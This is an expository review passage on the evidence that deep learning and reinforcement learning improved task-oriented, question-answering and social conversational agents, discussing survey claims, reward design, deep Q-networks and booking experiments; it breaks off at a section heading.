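# Evidence that deep learning and reinforcement learning have improved conversational agents

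## How conversational agents are built and trained

A conversational agent is a program that holds a dialogue with a person to answer questions, complete a task or chat. Many early agents followed rules written by their designers. Researchers have since relied increasingly on deep learning, which fits large neural networks to example data, and on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program improves by trial and error. Survey writers credit the combination of the two with improving agents across many tasks.

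### Three kinds of agent

In *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) sort conversational agents by purpose. Question-answering agents give a direct answer drawn from documents or a database. Task-oriented agents complete a task, such as booking a hotel. Social chatbots keep up a conversation for its own sake. The survey's main example of a chatbot is Microsoft's XiaoIce, which by then had attracted more than 660 million users. Gao and colleagues count Siri and Alexa as task agents, though in 2018 these could do little more than report the weather and play songs. One conversation may need all three kinds, as in the survey's opening example, where an office worker exchanges greetings with the agent, asks where sales are lagging and why, and has it arrange a meeting with a customer's chief technology officer.

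Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) use the same three classes in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*. They note that other surveys recognised only task and chat, and that question answering fits neither completely. A good task dialogue is short and keeps to a restricted subject, while a good chat may be long and change subject. Task dialogues are also easier to score because the user has a definite goal. A tester can compute the task success rate, which is the share of dialogues that meet that goal. Nobody has found an equally simple test of whether a chat reply was appropriate.

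Movie booking is a standard example of a task. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) includes a dialogue in which the user wants two tickets to *Zoolander 2* at the Regal Meridian 16 in Seattle, tomorrow at 9:25 pm. The agent knows none of this at the start. The user asks for tickets to the film for tomorrow. The agent asks which city and how many tickets, then offers a 9:25 showing. The user names the theater, and the agent makes the booking.

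A *slot* is a piece of information the task needs, and the agent's job is largely to fill the slots. A *dialogue act* is what a speaker does by talking. It consists of an intent, such as requesting or informing, and any slots and values the intent concerns.

| Slot | Value | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| moviename | Zoolander 2 | in the user's opening request |
| date | tomorrow | in the user's opening request |
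| city | Seattle | request(city) from the agent, inform(city=Seattle) from the user |
| numberofpeople | 2 | request(numberofpeople) from the agent, inform(numberofpeople=2) from the user |
| starttime | 9:25 pm | inform(starttime=9:25 pm) from the agent |
| theater | Regal Meridian 16 | inform(theater=Regal Meridian 16) from the user |

Users can also ask for the value of a slot. In another printed dialogue, the user wants three tickets for *10 Cloverfield Lane* and needs to know the theater and the start time. A rule-based agent books them without answering either question, and Li and colleagues count the dialogue as a failure.

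In *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace slots to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system that represented the user's request as a "frame", a collection of slots to fill. A *domain* is a subject area with its own slots, actions and database. Domains vary in size. Li and colleagues labelled 280 movie dialogues with 29 slots and 11 intents. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) includes a domain for Cambridge restaurants, where users can constrain the search on three slots, and one for laptops, where they can constrain it on eleven. The agent has five actions that involve no particular slot and three (request, confirm, select) for every slot, so it has more actions to choose among in a domain with more slots.

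### Four modules or one network

A classical task agent is a chain of four modules. Suppose the user types that they want to see the film in Seattle.

1. *Language understanding* turns the sentence into a dialogue act, inform(city=Seattle). To do so it has to identify the domain, the user's intent and the words that carry slot values.
2. The *state tracker* adds the city to the *dialogue state*, the system's record of what the user has said and wants so far.
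3. The *dialogue policy* looks at the state and picks the next action, here request(numberofpeople). At other turns the action might be a database search.
4. *Language generation* turns the action into a sentence asking how many tickets the user needs.

The first module sometimes misses a slot, attaches the wrong value to the right slot, or gets both the slot and the value wrong. Many trackers therefore keep a *belief state*, which gives a probability for each possible value of a slot.

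The policy determines what the agent does at each turn, and most RL work on task agents has focused on it. Li and colleagues give a rule-based agent and an RL agent the same *Zoolander 2* booking goal. The rule-based agent asks six questions, starting with the name of the film, which the user has just mentioned. The RL agent asks two questions and makes one offer before it books. These two dialogues were hand-picked, so they are weak evidence about average performance, but they show how a policy controls which questions an agent asks and when it books.

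Separate modules let engineers build and inspect each part independently. But Gao and colleagues point out that improving one module need not improve the whole, and that when the agent gives a bad reply, it can be hard to find the module at fault. The alternative is one neural network, trained as a whole, that maps the user's words straight to the reply. Training a network means sending small corrections backwards through every step of the computation, and these cannot pass through an ordinary database query. One early neural system therefore had to train its components separately. Other researchers later devised a "soft" lookup that returns probabilities over the entries, which allows the corrections to pass through.

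Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* that most commercial systems still used the modular chain. It is easier to interpret than a single network, which needs a lot of data and gives its builders little control.

By 2026, research on task agents had largely moved to using a single large language model (LLM), a network trained to predict the next word of text and then trained further to follow instructions. *CM2* (2026) describes a typical design. At each step, the model writes out some reasoning and then either replies to the user or calls a tool, an outside program such as a flight search. The tool's result becomes part of the conversation history, and the model bases its next step on the whole history. This history serves as the dialogue state, so the network needs no separate table of slots.

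### Learning from examples

Supervised learning trains a model to reproduce the responses in example data. The data are pairs $(x, y^*)$: for a dialogue agent, $x$ might be the conversation so far and $y^*$ what a human operator did next. The model computes its own output $f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers, or weights. A loss function $L$ measures how far that output falls from $y^*$. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of $N$ examples and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss:

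$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta L\big(y_i^*, f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. In older methods, experts chose which features of a sentence to use, such as its words or word pairs, and the model learned only how to weigh them. A deep network also learns the features. Its first layer typically maps each word to a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary, which often exceeds 100,000 words. Words with similar meanings end up with similar lists. Later layers combine these lists into a representation of the sentence or the whole dialogue. The agents of the late 2010s often used recurrent networks, which process a text one word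 at a time and update a running summary. To generate text, one such network encoded the user's message and a second produced the reply word by word from that encoding.

### Learning by trial and error

RL does without correct answers. The agent acts, something happens, and now and then it receives a number, the reward, that scores how things are going. For a dialogue agent the pieces are these:

- The *state* $s_t$ is the dialogue state at turn $t$.
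- The *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does at that turn, for example a dialogue act or a database query.
- The *reward* $r_t$ is the number it receives afterwards.
- An *episode* is one dialogue from beginning to end, lasting $T$ turns.
- The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule for picking an action in each state.

The agent's aim is a policy that makes the expected *discounted return* as large as possible:

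$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less.

Everything depends on the reward function. The benchmark of Casanueva and colleagues scores a dialogue $\mathcal{D}$ of $T$ turns as

$$20 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\mathcal{D}) - T$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\mathcal{D})$ is 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed. Success in 8 turns scores 20 − 8 = 12. Failure in 8 turns scores −8. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always takes 8 turns averages 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−8) = 8. With the benchmark's discount factor of 0.99, and with the 20 arriving at the last turn, the discounted return of the successful dialogue is about 10.9 instead of 12.

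On this scale, saving one turn is worth as much as raising the success rate by five percentage points. The benchmark allows up to 25 turns, so a success on the last turn scores −5, which is worse than giving up after 4 turns. Other researchers use different numbers, and Kwan and colleagues report that most also subtract a large penalty for failure.

Open conversation has no task whose completion can be rewarded. Gao and colleagues suggest rewarding user engagement instead, measured by how many turns people keep talking, whereas task agents are penalized for extra turns. Newer chat systems mostly get their reward from a model trained on people's comparisons of responses, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

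The agent also has to *explore*, because if it always picks the action that looks best so far, it may never find a better one. The usual remedy is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the best-looking one otherwise. Casanueva and colleagues started one of their agents at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and lowered it to 0.05 over 4,000 dialogues.

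### Two families of algorithm

One family of RL algorithms learns how good each action is. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew $Q$ exactly would need only to pick the action with the highest value. Real dialogues have far too many states for a table of values, so a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network with weights $\theta$ to estimate them. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, Q-learning adjusts the weights:

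$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_{\text{target}}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The symbol $a'$ ranges over the actions available in the new state, and $\alpha$ is again the step size. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one that uses the reward just received. The new estimate is that reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. $\theta_{\text{target}}$ is an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm refreshes only occasionally so that the new estimate doesn't shift with every weight update. At the last turn there is no next action, so the new estimate is just $r$.

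Credit travels backwards, so early questions acquire value even though the large reward arrives only at the end. If the final action, making the booking, always succeeds, its reward is 20 − 1 = 19 and its value settles at 19. The question before it, about the number of tickets, brings a reward of −1 and leads to a state worth 19, so its value is −1 + 0.99 × 19 = 17.81. The question before that is worth −1 + 0.99 × 17.81, or about 16.63.

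DQN was first developed for video games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same network design on seven Atari games from raw screen images, and it beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. An important part of the method was *experience replay*, in which the agent stores its past steps in a memory and learns from random samples of them. This lets it reuse each step many times and keeps it from learning only from its current actions. In the dialogue version that Gao and colleagues describe, the network's input is not a game screen but the last act of each speaker, the slots already filled, the turn number and the count of matching database entries. It outputs one value for each pair of dialogue act and slot.

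The other family, policy gradient, skips the values and adjusts the policy directly. The policy is a network that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s;\theta)$ of each action, and $J(\theta)$ is the expected discounted return under weights $\theta$. The REINFORCE algorithm estimates the gradient of $J$ from a single dialogue of $T$ turns:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)\sum_{h=t}^{T}\gamma^{h-t}r_h$$

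The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the action taken at turn $t$ more likely. The inner sum, over turns $h$ from $t$ to the end, is the discounted reward that followed the action, and it scales this change. The agent then updates its weights by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$. The estimate is noisy because a sensible question is penalized when the dialogue fails for some other reason. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a second model, the critic, to estimate the inner sum.

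Policy gradients suit LLMs, whose actions are words. Several research teams in 2026 use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts and scores each one relative to the others. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses groups of eight attempts. *MIMESIS* (2026) applies GRPO to agents that converse over many turns. It trains the model only on the agent's own words, with the user's words and the results of tool calls included only as history.

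### Why reinforcement learning appealed, and what it costs

Researchers applied RL to dialogue well before they applied deep learning to it. Kwan and colleagues date the first attempt to 1997, when Levin and two co-workers treated choosing the agent's next move as a decision process with states, actions and rewards.

Reinforcement learning was attractive mainly because the outcome of a dialogue, such as whether a booking went through, is known only near the end. Supervised learning trains the agent to match each example response without accounting for how that response affects later turns. Confirming a date takes an extra turn but may prevent a wrong booking five turns later, and a method that maximises the total return can in principle learn to make that trade. Working out which earlier actions led to the final reward is the *credit assignment* problem, which both families of algorithm are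 partly meant to solve.

In principle, RL can also learn behavior that its training data doesn't contain. An agent that copies a corpus inherits the habits of whoever produced it, and Casanueva and colleagues stress that those habits are not guaranteed to be the best ones. The corpus may also omit many situations. Li and colleagues add that users change over time and fixed rules cannot adapt to them. These are reasons to expect some gain from RL, provided the reward measures something users care about, but only experiments can show how large the gain is.

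The drawback of RL is that the agent needs someone to talk to while it learns. A supervised learner can study the same recorded dialogues repeatedly, but if an RL agent asks a different question, it gets a different answer, which the recording does not contain. Casanueva and colleagues conclude that a corpus can only give such an agent a head start. Training also takes many conversations. Their benchmark has 18 tasks, and they trained each algorithm ten times per task, for 4,000 dialogues each time. The total of 720,000 dialogues per algorithm is far more than any laboratory could pay people to hold. An untrained agent also fails often, which discourages real users from continuing and leaves it few successes to learn from, so it improves slowly.

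Researchers have mostly responded by letting the agent practise on a simulated user, a program that plays the user's part, and by training it before RL with supervised learning or dialogues from a simple rule-based agent. Both methods are still used with large language models. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, two Qwen3 language models first learn from 1,580 annotated dialogues with tool calls, then practise airline and retail tasks by RL, with another language model playing the customer.

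RL is no longer the only way to build a working task agent. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists three approaches: RL, supervised training on tool use, and prompting, in which the builder gives a ready-made LLM instructions without training it further.

The old difficulties also persist. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent against an LLM playing the customer and identified rare, late rewards and credit assignment as the main obstacles. Performance fell by up to 14 percentage points when they naively rewarded the agent at every turn, so they had to redesign the per-turn rewards by checking, on dialogues from training, which signals separated good attempts from bad ones.

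## What the surveys claim

The best-known claim that deep learning and RL together have improved conversational agents comes from the closing chapter of the survey by Gao and colleagues. They write that neural approaches draw on recent breakthroughs in both methods to improve dialogue agents significantly "across a wide range of tasks and domains". For task agents, they write that engineers used to build the dialogue manager by hand or tune each module separately with simple machine-learning models. Researchers "have begun to explore" using deep learning and RL to tune the whole system with less expert knowledge, and to keep tuning it as conditions change, so that it can "efficiently adapt to different tasks, domains and user behaviors".

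The first claim describes an achievement, but the second describes only what researchers had started to try, so it doesn't show that agents adapt to new users. Gao and colleagues list fast updating in a changing environment as an open challenge. They name two partial answers: a better exploration method for agents whose designers keep adding slots, and a way to detect a new domain's intents without retraining.

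They give no number or citation for either claim. In their opening chapter, which is more guarded than the closing one, they mention "promising results" but concede that neural methods had changed conversational AI more slowly than image processing, speech recognition or translation. They report that most commercial products combine neural models with symbolic methods, and that chatbots often still use hand-written rules for common requests such as "tell me a joke".

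### One framework for every kind of dialogue

Gao and colleagues can make one claim about such different agents because they treat every conversation as a series of decisions that RL could in principle optimize. They fill in the parts of the RL problem for each kind of agent:

| Agent | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | what the agent understands of the user's query | a clarifying question or an answer | relevance of the answer, few turns |
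| Task-oriented | what the agent understands of the user's goal | a dialogue act with its slot and value | task success rate, few turns |
| Social chatbot | the conversation so far and the user's intent | a response | engagement, measured in turns per session |
| Top-level bot | what the user broadly wants | an option | engagement, measured in turns per session |

An *option* is an action that lasts several steps. In the office worker's conversation, the top-level bot would hand the greetings to a chat agent, the sales questions to a question-answering agent and the meeting to a task agent. Each agent would choose its own replies until its part was finished.

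Some of these rewards favor short conversations and others favor long ones. Gao and colleagues address this conflict with the example of XiaoIce, which has more than 230 skills, most of them for completing tasks and answering questions. A skill that settles a request quickly shortens that session, but it makes XiaoIce more useful and so strengthens the user's attachment to it. Microsoft therefore optimizes the expected number of turns over the long run. That number measures how long people keep talking, which may not match how much they benefit.

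Describing a problem in RL terms does not show that RL solves it better than other methods. A chatbot trained only to copy human replies fits the same table, because it also has a state, chooses an action and could be scored by engagement. Gao and colleagues call the framework a useful design principle but write that its effectiveness for building systems "remains to be proved". Their two examples of its use are XiaoIce and Sounding Board, the winner of Amazon's 2017 contest for social chatbots. In both, a master program manages the conversation and calls on separate skills, but Gao and colleagues do not compare either system with a version built another way.

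### What a narrative survey can establish

The survey grew out of two tutorials that its authors gave at conferences in 2018, and it appeared as a monograph in February 2019. Gao and colleagues set out to show progress and remaining problems "via case studies". This is a narrative review, in which authors pick the studies they think important and explain them in prose. In a systematic review, authors publish their search terms and their rule for including a study, so that others can check whether they left out inconvenient results. A meta-analysis combines the measured differences from many studies into one pooled estimate of the effect.

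Gao and colleagues state no rule for including studies and do not pool results, so a reader cannot tell how large the average gain was or how many studies found none. They also describe individual studies mostly in words. For example, they write that an RL method for travel planning, in which one policy picks a subtask and another carries it out, gave "substantially faster learning speed and superior policies", but they report no success rate. This suits a tutorial, whose readers want to know how a method works, but it is weak support for a claim about a whole field.

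Gao and colleagues also reviewed a good deal of their own work in the survey. An overview of RL models for task dialogue by Kwan and colleagues gives a rough sense of how much. It lists 33 models, and its bibliography shows that Gao or Lihong Li co-wrote the papers behind ten of them, including eight of the 21 dated 2018 or earlier. The survey's industrial case studies come largely from Microsoft, where Gao and Galley worked. Gao and colleagues give a fair reason for this: companies such as Google and Baidu had published little about how their systems worked internally. People who write surveys usually work in the field, and nothing here suggests that the studies were unsound. But Gao and colleagues ran many of the experiments and chose which ones to discuss, so their summary is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

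In the same list, the task agents that learned by RL covered a narrow range. Of the 21 early models, eight learned to help people find a restaurant and six to sell movie tickets. The other seven covered travel planning, calendar entries, a guessing game and a software toolkit with several small domains. Gao and colleagues' phrase "wide range of tasks and domains" also included question answering and chat, but the improvements there came mostly from something other than RL.

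### Two causes in one claim

Either RL or deep learning could have produced most of the gain. Gao and colleagues' summary partly separates the two. For question answering from text, they credit neural reading models. They write that most of the best chatbots generate replies with neural machine translation methods, which learn from example pairs. They emphasize RL only when they discuss task agents.

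Reinforcement learning for dialogue had already been an important research area for about ten years when Frampton and Lemon reviewed it in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2009), well before researchers applied deep learning to it.

*A Survey on Dialog Management* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2020) credits RL and deep learning with separate improvements to dialogue systems. The first generation of systems followed rules. The second, which the survey traces to work Steve Young proposed at Cambridge in 2005, kept a belief state and improved its policy by RL. Dai and colleagues judge it far more robust than the rule-based systems. The third generation kept the same framework but used a neural network in each module. They consider it better in general, though it needs a large amount of labeled data. The survey gives no figures for either improvement,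 and the second generation's gain may not be due to RL alone, because those systems also tracked the user's wishes in a new way.

Four agents would be needed to divide the credit properly, all with the same task and the same users. The success rates below are invented to show the arithmetic:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deep network | 60% | 70% |
| With a deep network | 75% | 80% |

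Write $S(d, r)$ for the success rate, where $d$ is 1 if the agent has a deep network and $r$ is 1 if it learned by RL. The total gain is

$$S(1,1) - S(0,0) = \big[S(1,0) - S(0,0)\big] + \big[S(1,1) - S(1,0)\big] = 15 + 5 = 20$$

Here the deep network is added first, and RL adds five points. If RL is added first, RL and the network add ten points each. Researchers who compare only a hand-written agent with a deep RL agent can measure the 20-point gain but can't tell how much came from the network and how much from RL. To learn what RL does for a neural agent, they have to compare the two cells in the bottom row, which have the same network and the same data with and without RL.

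Comparing an agent before and after RL should be easy, because many agents already learn from recorded conversations before RL begins. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) includes one study of this general kind. It reports that a deep RL agent for strategic conversation beat a random agent, a rule-based agent and a supervised one, but does not give the margins.

Two more factors make it harder to credit progress to deep learning and reinforcement learning alone. The first is the large amount of conversational data that had become available, which Gao and colleagues credit for part of the recent progress. A new agent may beat an old one because it learned from more examples. The second is hand-written knowledge. When researchers start a deep Q-network on dialogues from a simple rule-based agent, the network learns its policy partly from a designer's rules. Gao and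 colleagues describe this step as essential in simulated studies.

### What other surveys concluded

Other surveys from 2017 to 2022 are more reserved, above all about RL and about new domains.

| Survey | Scope | How the authors chose studies | On gains from RL | On domains | On users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | deep learning for task and chat agents | no stated rule | mainly credit deep learning | a new domain still needs the modular chain | some generators pick up a user's way of speaking |
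| Gao and colleagues, 2018 | neural agents of all three kinds | no stated rule | credit RL and deep learning jointly | gains across a wide range | adaptation is work in progress |
| Dai and colleagues, 2020 | state tracking and policy in task agents | no stated rule | 80% completion with a simulated user, no baseline | poor scalability is a main shortcoming | discuss new intents, not individual people |
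| Kwan and colleagues, 2022 | RL for the policies of task agents | keyword search, citation graph, reference lists | promising, mainly in single domains | many algorithms scale badly to several domains | most tests use simulated users |

Chen and colleagues, who worked at Michigan State University and the retailer JD.com, describe recent advances as "overwhelmingly contributed by deep learning techniques". Their survey covers RL in a few paragraphs, as one of two ways to train a policy and as a way for chatbots to learn from interaction. They acknowledge that although everyday conversation data is plentiful, data for a particular domain is scarce, so engineers starting in a new domain still had to rely on the traditional chain of modules.

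Dai and colleagues, who worked at Alibaba, report that industry mainly used rule-based dialogue managers because these are stable and easy to interpret. Their team planned to move away from rules in four steps. First, a rule-based engine talks to a user simulator built on similar dialogue flows to produce a large set of dialogues. Second, a neural network learns from these dialogues by supervised learning until it roughly matches the engine. Third, RL against a better simulator or human trainers improves the network. Fourth, after launch, the team collects conversations with real users. At the time of writing, the RL model could complete 80% of dialogues with the simulated user on moderately complex tasks such as booking a meeting room. Dai and colleagues give no success rate for the rule-based engine or the supervised network, so readers can't tell how much RL added.

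Kwan and colleagues come closest to a systematic method. They searched a literature database for "dialogue policy" over the previous ten years, fed each result into a tool that maps related papers, and kept the papers that applied RL to the policies of task agents. They then checked those papers' reference lists for more. Others can repeat most of this search. But because it includes only work that used RL, the collection provides little evidence about how well agents do without it.

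Kwan and colleagues reach a narrower verdict than Gao and colleagues. In their 2022 preprint, they write that deep RL had achieved "successful results" in dialogue, mainly in single domains. In the journal version, they call the results "promising", with the same restriction. They report that task agents performed satisfactorily in movie booking, restaurant enquiries and even conversations that span several domains. But most of the methods needed large numbers of expert demonstrations, and most researchers had tested their improvements only against a simulator. They conclude that most existing methods "fail to generalize in an open and changing world", which comes close to denying that the methods had achieved the adaptation Gao and colleagues had hoped for. Kwan and colleagues name scarce data and unreliable evaluation as the main open problems.

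Kwan and colleagues also say that earlier surveys compared the results of RL agents unfairly, because the agents differ in all five parts of the set-up (environment, policy, state, action and reward). An agent with a higher success rate may have been trained and tested on an easier simulated user. Kwan and colleagues instead describe each of the five parts separately and, like the other surveys, do not pool results. Pooling would have been hard to justify, since an average over such different set-ups would not describe any of them.

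Two further surveys add little information about the size of the gains. Graßl's 2019 survey covered RL in social chatbots, information bots, task agents and personal assistants, but Kwan and colleagues found that it did not discuss progress on task agents well. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, 2022) reviewed RL methods for their "possible use" in language problems, mainly conversational systems.

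### Surveys from the era of large language models

Large language models changed what the surveys are about. "Reinforcement learning" now usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a gain in human preference ratings may apply only to individual replies rather than whole conversations.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models*, focus on work published since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They find that builders mostly tune models on single-turn question-and-answer data. Many open models learned to follow instructions over several turns only as a by-product of supervised training on mixed data. Researchers have records of real conversations, including two public collections of a million each. Two teams searched such records for signs of user approval or displeasure, but used the results to train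 models for single-turn instructions. Zhang and colleagues leave extracting data for longer exchanges to future research.

*Beyond Single-Turn*, by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), is the broadest recent survey, and they have since extended it to papers from April 2026. They report their search sources, keywords and selection criteria, which makes their selection easier to check than that of any earlier survey discussed here. They too find that much of the early progress with large language models came in single-turn settings.

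Li and colleagues also supply a test for claims about conversation. In a *static* evaluation, the conversation is fixed beforehand and the model only fills in replies. In an *interactive* one, the next thing the user says depends on the model's last reply. With $h_t$ for the conversation up to turn $t$, $r_t$ for the model's reply and $q_{t+1}$ for the next input, they write the interactive case as

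$$q_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the next input is drawn from a distribution that depends on the reply. A good clarifying question helps only in this setting, because in the static setting the user never answers it.

Many well-known results fall on the static side. MT-Bench, one of the first such tests, consists of 80 two-turn dialogues with the second question written in advance. A language model usually grades the replies and agrees with human graders more than 80% of the time. A higher MT-Bench score after preference training is therefore good evidence that people would like the replies better, but weak evidence that the model would manage a conversation better, for instance by asking for a missing fact at the right moment.

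Li and colleagues, much like Gao and colleagues, define success in a conversation as the expected sum of a score over all turns. The score can measure correctness, safety, user satisfaction or task completion. They list RL as one of four ways to improve the model itself, along with putting instructions and examples in the prompt, supervised training, and changing the network's design.

It remains hard to credit any one of these methods for improvements in medical assistants. Zhongjing, a Chinese medical model, went through further pre-training, then supervised training, then RLHF. Google trained its diagnostic system AMIE on medical questions, clinical notes and simulated consultations in which the system talked to itself and received automated feedback. In a randomized, double-blind study, AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians, and both specialists and the actors who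 played the patients rated it higher. This is strong evidence about conversation with people, but the study compared the finished system with doctors, so it cannot show how much each part of the training contributed.

When the survey reports the effect of a separate preference step, the measure is often poor. Qilin-Med, another Chinese medical model, went through supervised training and then direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Li and colleagues report further gains from this second step, with scores of 16.66 on BLEU-1 and 27.44 on ROUGE-1. Both metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues warned in 2017 that for open conversation such metrics agree weakly or not at all with human judgment.

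The newest studies in the survey focus on the conversation itself. One from 2026 found that diagnostic accuracy can fall substantially when a patient's behavior unfolds over several turns instead of being presented as one complete question. Dr. Assistant, a system also from 2026, addresses this weakness by using RL to train its model to ask patients better questions.

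## Learning to complete tasks

The main evidence that RL improves conversational agents comes from task-oriented agents. In several early experiments, a deep Q-network (DQN) learned by practising on a simulated user. Since 2025, the learner has usually been a language model that uses tools and practises whole conversations with a simulated customer.

### A deep Q-network that sells tickets

Gao and colleagues explain the basic method with a movie-booking agent from *BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2016). The agent's input is the five-part dialogue state from the opening section: the last act of each speaker, the filled slots, the turn number and the count of matching database entries. Each act and slot is *one-hot*, a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which act or slot it is. The whole input is a list of 268 numbers. It records that the user has named a city but not which city,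 so what the agent learns from a customer in Seattle also applies to one in Boston.

The list, $\mathbf{s}$, then passes through a network with two hidden layers of 256 units:

$$\mathbf{h}_1 = g(W_1\mathbf{s}),\qquad \mathbf{h}_2 = g(W_2\mathbf{h}_1),\qquad \mathbf{q} = W_3\mathbf{h}_2$$

The $W$s are the weights, and $g$ is a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero. The output $\mathbf{q}$ holds one $Q$ value for each action. Most actions are pairs of a dialogue act and a slot, but a few, such as greeting or closing, need no slot. The movie agent had 39 actions. Designers can delete pairs that make no sense, such as a ticket seller asking the customer for the price. Once trained, the agent chooses the action with the largest $Q$ value. If that action is request(numberofpeople), it asks how many tickets the user wants.

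Training this network from scratch failed. The reward was 40 for a successful booking and −10 for a failure, with 1 subtracted for each turn. An agent choosing actions at random made no successful bookings in thousands of dialogues, so it never received the reward of 40. It could learn only to give up early, because failing after 2 turns scored −12 and failing after 20 scored −30.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy was *replay buffer spiking*, which meant filling the DQN's memory of past steps in advance with 100 dialogues between the simulated user and a simple rule-based agent. The rule-based agent succeeded only 18.3% of the time, but a single successful dialogue could be enough to start learning. Without spiking, none of the methods they tried succeeded even once. Using 1,000 dialogues instead of 100 gave a faster start but a worse final policy. Lipton and colleagues distinguish spiking from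 imitation because the network doesn't have to copy the rule-based agent's choices, only to learn that a large reward exists.

After 20,000 simulated training dialogues, the plain DQN completed 26.9% of 10,000 test dialogues, and a Bayesian version that explored better completed 50.3%. The simulator made random errors to mimic faulty speech recognition and language understanding. The plain DQN finished less than nine points above the crude agent used to start its training. Lipton and colleagues also collected 398 sessions with people, but these compared only the two kinds of DQN. The experiment shows how to get deep RL working in dialogue at all, but it provides little evidence of how RL compares with a carefully written policy.

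### Travel booking with two levels of policy

Booking a trip is harder than booking a film because the parts of a trip depend on each other. The hotel check-in has to come after the flight lands, and the number of guests has to match the number of tickets. The dialogues are also longer, so the reward at the end is even harder to reach by trial and error. *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2017) splits the policy in two. A top-level policy picks a subtask, such as booking the flight, and a low-level policy picks the individual dialogue acts until that subtask is finished. A single state tracker covers both subtasks so that the agent can check the constraints between them.

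Both policies are DQNs, but they learn from different rewards. An *internal critic* inside the agent rewards the low-level policy for finishing the current subtask. The top-level policy learns from the user's reward, $r^e$. If a subtask takes $N$ steps, its value is

$$Q_1(s_t,g) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k r^e_{t+k} + \gamma^N \max_{g'} Q_1(s_{t+N},g')\Big]$$

This is ordinary Q-learning with a whole subtask in place of a single action. The sum is the reward the agent collects during the subtask, and the last term is the value of the best next subtask. The top level makes only a handful of decisions in a forty-turn dialogue, which makes it much easier to work out which decision led to success.

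Peng and colleagues compared this agent with a flat DQN, which had no subtasks, and with two hand-written policies. The short rule-based agent asked about a chosen subset of slots. The thorough one went through every slot in a fixed order. Both RL agents started with 100 dialogues from the short rule-based agent in their memory. The simulated users came in three types: type A had fixed requirements, type B would consider other flights if the first choice was unavailable, and type C would consider other hotels. These are the success rates over 2,000 test dialogues:

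| Agent | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule-based | 32.2% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Thorough rule-based | 53.5% | 38.5% | 34.0% |
| Flat DQN | 43.7% | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| Two-level DQN | 63.2% | 60.0% | 62.2% |

Using RL alone, the flat DQN succeeded less often than the thorough rule-based agent with two types of user and about as often with the third, although it needed about half as many turns. The two-level agent had a higher success rate than both. It beat the thorough rules by 10 to 28 points and also kept its dialogues short. Most of its advantage over the flat DQN came from a designer's division of the task into subtasks. Gao and colleagues describe a later method that finds subtasks by itself in successful dialogues and gets results competitive with an expert's division.

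Twelve people from the researchers' institutions then held 225 conversations with the two RL agents. The two-level agent succeeded significantly more often (p < 0.01) and got higher ratings for naturalness and coherence. The flat agent tended to jump between the flight and the hotel. No rule-based agent took part, so the gain over rule-based agents was shown only in simulation.

### Searching a database with probabilities

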